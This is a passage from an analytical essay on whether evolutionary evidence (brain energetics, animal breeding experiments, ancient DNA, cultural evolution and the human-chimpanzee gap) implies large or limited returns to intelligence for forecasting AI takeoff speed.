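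Yudkowsky's rule, that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage, leaves room for some improvements. It doesn't cover an enhancement that needs hundreds of coordinated changes, because that isn't simple, and natural selection may have missed minor ones. An evolutionary disadvantage also means only fewer descendants, which may not matter to someone who takes a drug to become smarter.

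Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn the argument into a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes to improve the human body or mind must explain why people have not already evolved that way. They compare evolution to a great engineer whose work amateurs are unlikely to improve, and identify three places where the comparison fails.

**Changed trade-offs.** Evolution fitted people to the lives of hunter-gatherers, who were often short of food. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, so extra brain growth in the womb or in infancy could have starved mother or child. Most people in rich countries now have more food than they need. The fact that evolution did not make brains larger is therefore not a reason to reject a treatment that would enlarge the brain but require more calories. The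 case for a drug that lets people sleep less is weaker, because sleep does more than save energy. Until scientists know what else it does, they cannot assume that people with plenty of food can safely sleep less.

**Different values.** Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is often not what people want. For example, many people use contraception, but selection would work against an innate ability to switch off fertility at will. Intelligence may be a milder case. If a hunter invented a better fish trap, the whole band would eat better, including the children of rivals who copied it. His own children would get only part of the benefit, so selection would have produced less inventiveness than was good for the band.

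**Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution could not produce some improvements. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of silicon chips, which no cell could make. Evolution can also get stuck when a step towards an improvement is harmful. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller one becomes inflamed more easily, so selection may preserve an organ that a surgeon can remove. Other improvements are unfinished because useful mutations spread slowly. Even the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which selection has favoured strongly for 5,000 to 10,000 years, has reached only about 35 per cent of the world's adults.

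The challenge is a sensible test for pills, which are crude interventions in a complicated body. It is much less useful for finding the limits of intelligence, because so many improvements can pass it.

### How much energy a brain is worth

An animal can use a calorie for its brain, immune system, muscles or young. Yudkowsky argues that if another calorie would add more to fitness in the immune system than in the brain, animals that shift energy from the brain to the immune system will leave more descendants. As the shift continues, extra protection from disease becomes less useful and the remaining brain tissue more valuable, until the two gains are equal. In a species near equilibrium, another calorie should therefore add about as much fitness in the brain as in any other use.

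Brains stop growing when using a calorie for extra thinking adds less fitness than using it elsewhere, which can happen long before extra thinking becomes useless. The limit on brain size is therefore weak evidence for the sceptic's view that greater intelligence has little use. If energy became easier to obtain, a larger brain would increase fitness again.

Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of human brains that larger brains were still producing appreciably more thought, and that better thought was still producing more descendants. A mutation might let the brain do its usual work on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would hardly help, selection will shrink the brain and the saved energy will go to other uses. If more thinking would still help enough, selection can instead enlarge the brain until it uses more energy than before, because each unit of energy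 now produces more thought. Economists call this effect, in which efficiency increases total use, the Jevons paradox. Human ancestors evolved brains that were both better organised and much larger, which fits the second case.

A simple model shows how strong the returns had to be. Let b be the energy an animal spends on its brain and e the brain's efficiency, so that it does an amount of thinking C = eb. Thinking adds V(C) to fitness, and each unit of energy would add λ if the animal spent it elsewhere. Selection then increases b until

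e × V′(eb) = λ.

If V(C) = kC^α, with α between 0 and 1, the solution is

b = (kαe^α/λ)^(1/(1−α)),

which rises with e. When α is one half, for example, doubling the brain's efficiency doubles the energy it is worth giving it. If fitness instead rises with the logarithm of thinking, V(C) = k ln(C), the solution is b = k/λ, and better efficiency leaves the brain the same size. If returns diminish faster than a logarithm, the brain shrinks. So if greater efficiency is what enlarged human brains, the returns to thinking diminished more slowly than a logarithm throughout that growth.

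Nobody can say how much more slowly, because nobody knows how much more efficient the brain became. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If energy use rose in proportion to size and only efficiency changed, the model's result depends heavily on how large the gain in efficiency was.

| Gain in efficiency | Implied α | Added fitness benefit from doubling the amount of thinking |
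|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.67 | 59% |
| 4 times | 0.50 | 41% |
| 16 times | 0.33 | 26% |
| 256 times | 0.20 | 15% |

Yudkowsky agrees that the fossils show very little about how large the returns to intelligence are, but he thinks they refute the extreme view that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Going from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took millions of years, during which the way brains work also improved, but it did not take a brain a hundred times larger.

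Larger brains can also make improvements in brain organisation more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to an innovation that costs $1 million and makes everything a company does 1 per cent better, which is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Better organisation may have made larger brains worth growing, which in turn made further improvements in organisation more valuable.

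### Other reasons why brains might have grown

The main rival explanation is that food became easier to get. In the model, halving λ doubles brain size even when returns are only logarithmic. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (Pontzer et al., 2016) measured energy use in people and other apes and found that, after allowing for body size, people used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, which is enough to run a human brain. Our ancestors therefore did not have to get all the energy for their brains by cutting back on other organs. Meat and cooking probably supplied part of the extra energy. This weakens Yudkowsky's inference, but less than it seems to, because hunting and cooking are themselves things that clever animals do. If our ancestors got the extra food because they had better brains, the food was one of the returns to intelligence.

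A preference for clever mates may also have raised the value of thinking (k in the model). Brains could then grow a great deal without helping their owners achieve much more in the outside world.

We cannot tell from differences among living people how much a larger brain adds to intelligence. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3. If the standard deviation of brain size is 10 per cent, people with brains 25 per cent larger than average would score about 11 IQ points above average. Part of this modest difference could come from better nutrition or fewer childhood infections, which would increase both brain size and IQ. John von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an ordinary person, but his brain was nowhere near twice as large, so something other than size must account for most of his ability.

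Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, which suggests that modern human brains could have grown larger and that selection has not recently favoured size strongly. This is evidence against the idea that brains kept growing as long as growth improved reproductive success. Yudkowsky accepts that the reproductive returns to intelligence may have levelled off, so that improvements in efficiency now make brains smaller without making people less intelligent. Such a levelling-off would not show that more capable minds are hard to build, since extra intelligence may simply have stopped adding descendants.

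### The price of a large head

The brain's share of the body's energy is largest early in life. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, the brain accounts for 60 per cent of a newborn's metabolism. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* that the brain's energy use peaks in childhood at about 66 per cent of what the body uses at rest. Children's bodies grow most slowly at around the same age, which suggests that brain and body compete for energy.

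Childbirth may set another limit. Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, which makes it harder to give birth to a baby with a large head. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to explain why no mutant with a head three times the normal size has ever taken over. He is less sure that average heads are at the limit, since many people have larger ones and their mothers survived. The human brain also does most of its growing after birth. Extending that growth would have avoided the limit set by the pelvis, but it would have prolonged children's dependence on their parents, which Bostrom and colleagues note was far more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

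Some researchers doubt that the pelvis limits a baby's size. Dunsworth and colleagues argued in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012) that birth comes when the mother can no longer supply the energy the growing baby needs. People cannot sustain much more than twice their resting energy use for months, and pregnant women approach that level by the ninth month. The researchers calculated that a pelvis about three centimetres wider would let a human baby be born as mature as a newborn chimpanzee. Some women already have a pelvis that wide, and it does not seem to make walking harder. If this is right, the limit at birth is mostly another limit on energy.

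### Breeding cleverer fish and flies

Biologists can test whether intelligence has drawbacks by breeding animals for it. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies this way in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain*. They let pairs breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They continued some lines with the offspring of parents whose brains were large for their body size, and others with the offspring of parents whose brains were small for their body size. After only two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9 per cent larger than in the small-brained lines.

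The large-brained female guppies did better in a test where they had to learn which of two quantities of symbols marked the way to food. But compared with the small-brained lines, fish in the large-brained lines had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. Healy and Rowe (2013) doubted that the test showed better learning rather than some other difference in behaviour. The differences in gut size and offspring are harder to dispute, although the experiment did not compare the large-brained fish with ordinary guppies.

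A laboratory tank lacks most of the dangers that a better brain might help a fish avoid. In a later experiment, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal and colleagues put fish from both lines into artificial streams with a predator for five months. Survival was 13.5 per cent higher among large-brained females than among small-brained ones, but brain size made no clear difference to male survival. As a very rough estimate, multiplying the females' relative survival (1.135) by their relative brood size (0.81) gives 0.92, so large-brained females would leave about 8 per cent fewer young. This fits the equal-margins argument, which predicts that gains and losses nearly cancel for small changes around an equilibrium. In a stream with more predators or more food, large-brained females could easily leave more young instead.

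Fruit flies have shown a similar pattern. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies lay eggs on two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Hours later they offered the same flavours without quinine, and bred the next generation from the eggs laid on the one that had never been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore had more offspring. After about 15 generations, the flies had become markedly better at avoiding that flavour, and they also learned faster with new flavours.

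In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki raised larvae from the fly lines bred for better learning on scarce food, alongside competitors from another strain, and did the same with larvae from unselected lines. The larvae bred for learning consistently did worse than the unselected larvae. Carl Zimmer reported in the New York Times article *Lots of Animals Learn, but Smarter Isn't Better* (2008) that about half of the fast learners survived, compared with 80 per cent of the ordinary flies.

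*Learning Ability and Longevity* (Burger et al., 2008) reports a trade-off in both directions between learning and lifespan. Flies from the fast-learning lines lived about 15 per cent shorter lives than ordinary flies, and flies from lines that other researchers had bred for long life were about 40 per cent worse at learning.

Both experiments support the sceptic in one respect. Brain size and learning can change within a few generations, so guppies would probably already have larger brains if these were clearly worthwhile. But both experiments also found that greater ability was available and came with drawbacks, not that it was unavailable or useless. The drawbacks may be greater in the laboratory than over long periods in nature, because rapid selection favours genes with large side effects that later mutations could reduce. They may also be different in mammals. Navarrete and colleagues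 (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared 100 mammal species and found no tendency for those with larger brains to have smaller guts.

### Whether human brains have shrunk

If human brains have become smaller, the returns to brain size may recently have been negative. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, analysed nearly a thousand skulls of humans and their ancestors to find when the trend in brain size changed. They found that growth sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on writing and on one another's knowledge, and so needed smaller brains. They compared this to ant colonies, which divide up work that no single ant could do.

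Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) disputed the result in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* More than half of the skulls came from the past hundred years, and only 23 covered the period in which the shrinkage supposedly happened. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no change in brain size in the past 30,000 years, and probably none since our species appeared. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that other collections of skulls also show a decrease, and that only its date and cause are in doubt.

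There are too few skulls to establish that brains shrank as recently as 3,000 years ago. An earlier decrease is more plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that people became less intelligent. Bodies may have become smaller too, or brains may have become more efficient in the way Yudkowsky describes.

### What ancient DNA shows

Researchers can look for selection on thinking in genes, without relying on skulls. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Gene variants can become more or less common without selection, for example through migration or chance, so the paper tests whether the date at which someone lived helps predict their variants after allowing for how closely they were related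 to everyone else in the sample.

For traits that depend on many genes, the researchers used polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in people today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for household income rose by 1.12 and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the change came before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trends weakened towards zero. The change was spread so widely across the genome that the three trends remained statistically significant until the researchers had removed between 449 and 1,056 regions.

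A standard deviation here is a unit of the score, not of intelligence. If a score explains 5 per cent of the variation in test results, an increase of 0.74 standard deviations predicts a rise of only about 2.5 IQ points. This assumes that the variants had the same effects in the Stone Age as they have now. At 29 years per generation, the score rose by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation.

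Mixing between populations can easily create false trends in studies like this. A simple analysis of height, for example, showed a highly significant change over time that disappeared once the researchers corrected for ancestry. To check the trend for schooling, they weighted the genetic variants using data from East Asia, where patterns of ancestry are unrelated to those in ancient Europe, and found the same result. Comparisons within families, which ancestry cannot distort, gave much weaker evidence for the trend.

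The trends are therefore probably real, but what selection was favouring is unknown. Akbari and colleagues stress that nobody could have measured schooling or test scores in societies without writing. Many of the same variants are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. Variants associated with brain volume showed no trend. In Iceland over the past century, selection has worked against variants associated with more schooling. In the Broad Institute's public summary, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, the researchers caution that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter. The study covers only one region, and they expect to find selection on some of the same traits elsewhere.

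If any of the trend came from an advantage in thinking, then people 10,000 years ago could still have benefited from more intelligence. The absence of a trend in brain volume would fit the view that improvements came from better organisation rather than larger size. The evidence is too indirect to establish either claim, but it does not support the sceptic's view.

### Limits that apply only to biological brains

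Most of the known disadvantages of a large brain come from having a body. The brain's energy comes from food that pregnancy, growth and the immune system also need. The head has to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth or finish growing afterwards, while parents feed a helpless child. Genes have to build the organ out of living cells, and natural selection can alter it only through steps that are each immediately beneficial. None of these limits applies to a computer. AI developers can give all three of Bostrom and Sandberg's answers, because computers run on electricity instead of food, their owners want something other than descendants, and engineers can use materials and plans that evolution could not.

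The equal-margins argument still applies to a company buying computing power, but the trade-offs are different. The company stops buying when another dollar would earn more elsewhere, just as selection stops enlarging a brain when another calorie would add more to fitness elsewhere. In the model above, if using energy for the brain meant giving up a tenth as much elsewhere, the best brain size would be ten times as large if returns are logarithmic and a hundred times as large if α is one half. Animals provide no evidence on whether either curve continues that far.

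Other limits may also apply to machines. Signals take longer to cross a larger system, although they travel at about 200 million metres a second in optical cables, compared with at most about 100 in nerves. Chips also produce heat, which costs money to remove. If human brains stopped growing because additional neurons contributed little to thinking, machines might gain little from additional processors. Machines would also face the same limit if brains stopped growing because more thinking could not supply missing information, such as where a deer had gone.

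The size of the human brain is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because the brain's need for food and the difficulty of childbirth could have stopped its growth by themselves. The guppies and flies give some reason to think that the burden on the rest of the body matters most, since breeding apparently made both more capable and the losses were in gut size, brood size and survival. But guppies have far more room for improvement than people do, and nobody has run the experiment on an animal already as intelligent as a human.

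## What separates humans from chimpanzees

The comparison most often cited as evidence of large returns to intelligence is between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only about six million years ago. Yet there are about eight billion humans, some of whom have walked on the Moon, and perhaps 250,000 chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what people do with their forests. If the larger brain made all of that difference, a machine that surpassed people by a similar margin might achieve things as far beyond us as spaceflight is beyond chimpanzees.

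The brain explains only part of the difference, contrary to this argument. People have had brains of roughly modern size for about 300,000 years, but for about 96 per cent of that time nobody farmed. The astronauts differed from the earliest modern humans mostly in what they knew. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate knowledge and have accumulated very little, so something about the human brain must matter too. Researchers disagree about whether people are better at solving problems for themselves or mainly better at learning from one another.

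### More neurons of the same kind

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the cells in whole brains by dissolving the tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Larger rodent brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to hold 86 billion. Primate brains gain neurons nearly in proportion to their weight, which implies that a chimpanzee has about 28 billion, a third of the human number.

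Neuron counts may explain why elephants, with brains three times as large as ours, are not more intelligent than people. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, but only 5.6 billion of them were in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer where much of reasoning takes place. A human cortex has about 16 billion. But the number of cortical neurons cannot be the whole explanation, since another team estimated that pilot whales have 37 billion.

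Herculano-Houzel's finding can support either side. If having three times as many ordinary neurons was enough to get primates to the Moon, the returns to extra brainpower look enormous. But a brain that is only an enlarged primate brain may also seem too ordinary to explain the Moon landing, which leaves more for culture to explain. The neuron count also doesn't measure how neurons are connected. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better algorithms. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so humans would have appeared much sooner if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough. That inference is uncertain, because the energy a large brain needs could also have slowed the evolution of larger brains.

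### Explorers who starved among well-fed neighbours

Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, state the strongest form of the case for culture, writing that people "are not very bright" and that our success as a species is not due to our intelligence. They ask the reader to imagine parachuting into a central African forest with 19 friends and no equipment, to compete against 20 capuchin monkeys from Costa Rica. They expect more monkeys than people to be alive after six months. The monkeys' advantage would be partly physical, since they climb better and do not need cooked food, but few readers would know how to make a net or which plants are poisonous.

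People who live in such places rely on cumulative culture, knowledge that generations pass on and improve beyond what one individual could invent. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes what the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic had to know. They made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with needles finer than the thread. They heated snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat. Having no springy wood, they made short bows from driftwood or antler and lashed sinew along the back to keep the bow from breaking where bending stretches it.

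In 1845 the British naval officer Sir John Franklin sailed into the Canadian Arctic with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd writes in *Culture* that the Inuit had by then been raising children in the area for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the local Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and his crew survived.

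Franklin's party may also have been too large for the land to feed. Nicholas Bayne, of the London School of Economics, points out that they had no interpreters and did not look for Inuit villages. A decade earlier, John and James Ross had taken a smaller party to a nearby region, befriended an Inuit community and survived four Arctic winters. Their success still supports the cultural account, because they survived by learning what the Inuit knew.

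The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian outback in 1861, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men ate nardoo, a clover-like plant containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the Yandruwandha also ate nardoo but removed the enzyme when they prepared it. They took in the expedition's last survivor, John King, and saved his life.

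Such techniques can develop without anyone understanding why they work. Chudek and colleagues imagine a young hunter who measures the arrows of the three most successful hunters he knows and makes his own to the average length. If every generation does this, arrows approach the best length even though nobody has studied aerodynamics. Individual reasoning can sometimes even do harm. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people who process it only until it tastes safe can still slowly poison themselves. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* cites Henrich's account of this case as an example of people needing to follow a tradition even when they think it is unnecessary.

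These cases show that human intelligence is not enough to live in the Arctic or the outback without local knowledge. They do not show how much intelligence matters, because everyone involved had a human brain. In two winters, Amundsen learned skills that no chimpanzee could ever learn. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they argue that this advantage does not by itself explain how people came to live almost everywhere.

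### How a population can lose a skill

If knowledge depends on a whole population, a small group might lose skills even though its members are as intelligent as ever. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia. He wrote that over about 8,000 years, Tasmanians probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs, among other things.

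In his model, each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, and occasionally a learner surpasses the teacher. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

A larger population is more likely to produce an exceptionally good copy, which everyone in the next generation can then imitate. Skill therefore increases only if the population size, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, about 620 people are enough. A harder skill, with α nine times β, requires about 4,500. An island of 4,000 people would keep improving at the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one.

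Individual ability is also important in the model. If better learners reduced α by an amount equal to β, the population needed to maintain a skill would fall by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so a modest improvement in learning would help as much as nearly tripling the population.

The model's explanation of what happened in Tasmania is doubtful. Read (2006) argues in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* that it does not fit the archaeological data. Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) also reject the broader use of such models to explain prehistory. When Henrich and many colleagues objected, Vaesen and colleagues replied that they had denied only that population size explained the patterns archaeologists had found, not that it could matter.

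The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better example. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in the 1850s and 1860s found that the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and so could not hunt caribou or catch many of the plentiful local fish. The Polar Inuit remembered these tools but could not make them. When migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately and their population grew, so they evidently had not abandoned the tools as useless. They were intelligent, knew that kayaks were possible and would have benefited from them, but had failed to reinvent them in about 40 years.

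### Children and apes on the same tests

If people differ from apes mainly in how well they learn from others, children should surpass apes at social tasks before they surpass them at physical ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orang-utans. The physical tasks involved keeping track of a hidden reward, picking the larger of two quantities or using a stick to reach something. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

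Children and chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of the physical tasks right, and orang-utans got 59 per cent. Chimpanzees did better than children on the task that involved using a stick. On the social tasks, children scored about 74 per cent, while both ape species scored between 33 and 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills that appear early and allow children to absorb their group's knowledge.

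Frans de Waal and colleagues (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that using human testers gave the children an advantage. The children had to read the intentions of their own species, with a parent nearby, while the apes had to read those of another species through a barrier. Upbringing may matter too. *The Role of Socio-communicative Rearing Environments* (Russell, Lyn and colleagues, 2011) compared apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes raised in constant communication with people. The human-raised apes did better, especially at communication. Some of the social gap that Herrmann and colleagues found may therefore come from the children's experience and the design of the tests.

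The equal scores on physical tasks also don't show that people and chimpanzees reason about objects equally well. A follow-up study, *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014), compared children between two and four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead, while the apes had hardly improved. But the children had also spent two more years learning from adults, so the study doesn't show how much of their progress came from their own reasoning.

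Raising an ape among people comes closer to isolating the effect of the brain, because it gives the animal access to human culture. The most successful case is Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to understand spoken English. In *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) gave Kanzi, then eight, and a two-year-old girl 660 unusual requests, such as putting one object in another. Kanzi responded correctly to 72 per cent and the girl to 66. But the girl's language kept developing, while Kanzi's never came close to an adult's. An ape's brain limits how much the ape can get from human culture, though Kanzi's case doesn't show whether the limit is in social learning or in reasoning more generally.

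### Dividing the credit

Yudkowsky treats the human advantage over chimpanzees, such as our having nuclear weapons, as a problem of dividing credit. If we credit part of that advantage to our larger population, we cannot also credit that part to writing or to better brains. He compares this to an investment portfolio that gained 20 per cent last year, where the more of the gain came from shares, the less came from bonds.

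Credit cannot be divided neatly between causes that depend on each other, as Yudkowsky recognises. Suppose that achievement equals individual ability multiplied by accumulated knowledge, and that people have ten times as much of each as chimpanzees, so they achieve a hundred times as much. Losing either advantage would remove 90 per cent of the total, so if each were credited with what its loss would remove, the two shares would add up to 180 per cent. Brains and culture also evolved together. Chudek and colleagues argue that our ancestors already relied on learning from one another 1.8 million years ago. If so, much of the growth in brain size took place in creatures that used their brains partly to acquire culture. The relevant question for forecasting AI is how much more an agent would achieve if its ability rose while the knowledge available to it stayed the same.

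The gap between humans and chimpanzees could be weak evidence about the returns to greater intelligence if it came from a one-time gain. The ability to accumulate knowledge may be such a gain. In a simple version of Yudkowsky's example, a society's lasting output is its population multiplied by the proportion of their thinking that its members share. A thousand individuals who share 1 per cent therefore produce more than a hundred million who share nothing. If those thousand shared everything, their output would rise a hundredfold, but it would still be only a thousandth of what a hundred million people produce by sharing 1 per cent. Most of the benefit came from beginning to share at all, which AI cannot do a second time.

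Yudkowsky objects that the printing press seems to have brought greater gains than writing or speech had, which would be odd if humans had passed the important threshold long ago. People may also have realized only a small part of what communication allows, since they cannot transfer a complete skill from one mind to another, as copies of an AI could.

Another possible threshold is generality. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* supposes that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so that no greater kind of mind exists. Yudkowsky finds this less plausible than a threshold of communication. Some people never manage to understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand the subject.

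Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species has crossed them all, especially when people cannot rewrite their own minds, expand onto new hardware or carry out billions of steps of reasoning without error. This is a good reason not to assume that progress ends at the human level. It is weaker evidence that greater intelligence will bring another gain as large as the last, because some of the abilities people lack, such as expanding onto new hardware, come from being software and would benefit a machine no more intelligent than a person.

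### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is the best argument for expecting AI to improve suddenly. But in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution was not selecting them for it. A chimpanzee's life depends very little on making tools, doing science or passing on knowledge. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but evolution does not favor a change because it would help distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others even when the group gains a great deal.

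Once our ancestors began to depend on such abilities, selection for them increased and they improved quickly. Christiano thinks abrupt changes are common in features that nobody is trying to improve. But AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly. He does not expect an early AI to be like a chimpanzee, which has most of the machinery of a human mind but almost none of its practical value.

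Yudkowsky replied in their 2021 exchange that evolution had not selected people for nuclear engineering either, but a brain selected for things like chipping stone and outwitting other people could also build a reactor. He concluded that a small change to an ape's brain had improved performance in many fields at once. He thought this was a fact about which minds are possible and would hold whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

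Both arguments have some force. Human evolution shows that a modest change in design can greatly widen what a mind can do, but developers who aim for usefulness might already have a system nearly as useful just before they find such a change.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks why chimpanzees never evolved better cultural skills. He gives a 45 per cent chance that the main reason is that such skills would have been useful but selection did not favour them, which is the explanation Christiano's argument needs. He gives a 40 per cent chance that it is that the skills are not much use to animals without other human abilities, and 15 per cent that they are too complicated for such animals to evolve. He stresses that these are very rough guesses.

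Culture could abruptly become more useful if it depends on accurate copying. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts an average of ten attempts, counting the one that fails. At 95 per cent it lasts 20, and at 99 per cent it lasts 100. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, even under steady selection for usefulness. But as one reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* pointed out, some skills are easier to copy than others. If catching a fish becomes teachable long before building a house does, the total stock of culture may grow gradually even if each skill becomes teachable suddenly.

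Ngo also doubts that AI developers will avoid evolution's mistakes. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. The AI researcher Rohin Shah answered that Christiano's argument requires developers to keep choosing whichever systems are more useful, not to be clever, and that evolution never selected for technology in this way. Shah compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and, thanks to his training, learns it unusually fast. The student's ability in algebra jumps only because he had been studying something else.

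This reply is convincing if developers can measure the usefulness they want. But Ngo points out that they may instead train a system on whatever is easiest to score and hope that it develops broader abilities. If it does, those abilities could appear as abruptly as human technology did.

### Machines that start with human culture

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the sudden rise of humans had causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, because genes carry almost none of it to the next generation. Culture let our ancestors pass on more of what they learned. AI developers have no equally large loss to eliminate, because they can save a trained model and reuse its data. Language models also begin with much of what people have learned over thousands of years, because developers train them on human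 writing.

If the cultural account is right, a model that already has human knowledge cannot repeat the leap from apes to people by acquiring that knowledge again. Moderately more intelligence would help the model use the knowledge better but would not bring a comparable transformation. If individual intelligence explains most of the leap, a machine far above the human level could learn much more from the same books than any person has, just as people can learn from a library that is useless to a chimpanzee.

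AI could still have a large effect if the cultural account is right. Developers can duplicate a trained model exactly, so whatever one copy learns through further training can pass to all the others without loss. In Henrich's model, this would reduce α to zero. A thousand copies that tried different variations on a skill and then all adopted the best one would improve by 7.5β in each round, and a million copies would improve by 14.4β, slightly less than twice as much. Shorter rounds could matter much more, since about 9,000 day-long rounds fit into a human generation of 25 years. But the model describes people imitating crafts, and many problems require experiments that take longer than a day. Extra copies would also add nothing if they all tried the same variation.

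If individual intelligence matters most, the main progress to watch is in a single system's ability to solve new problems, but if culture matters most, large numbers of merely human-level systems could be just as important, provided they keep and share what they learn.

Ngo proposes a thought experiment to help settle what evolution shows. Suppose people bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they succeeded. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a jump similar to the one in human history, but thinks Christiano would expect much steadier progress. Nobody could run the experiment on monkeys, but researchers could try a version with simulated agents, selecting one population for individual success and another for passing on useful skills, to see whether culture still appeared suddenly in the second.

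Experiments on AI systems could test the value of individual intelligence more directly. Researchers could give models of different ability the same books, tools and working time, and separately let many copies of one model build on each other's results over many rounds. The solutions to the test problems would have to be absent from the training text, because a more capable model may also remember more of that text. The results would favour the individual account if stronger models solved problems that weaker ones could not solve even after long cooperation, and the cultural account if cooperation closed most of the gap.

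The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky needs a different test, since even a large return to individual intelligence could arrive gradually. A sudden leap in overall usefulness would count strongly against Christiano's view if many well-funded developers had been trying to increase it for years. A sudden leap in an ability that developers had ignored would fit both views.

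## What higher ability earns among people

Comparing people is a more direct way than comparing species to see what extra intelligence brings an individual, because people differ in ability while sharing much the same culture. Researchers have tested hundreds of thousands of young people and looked up what they were doing decades later.

### What an IQ score measures

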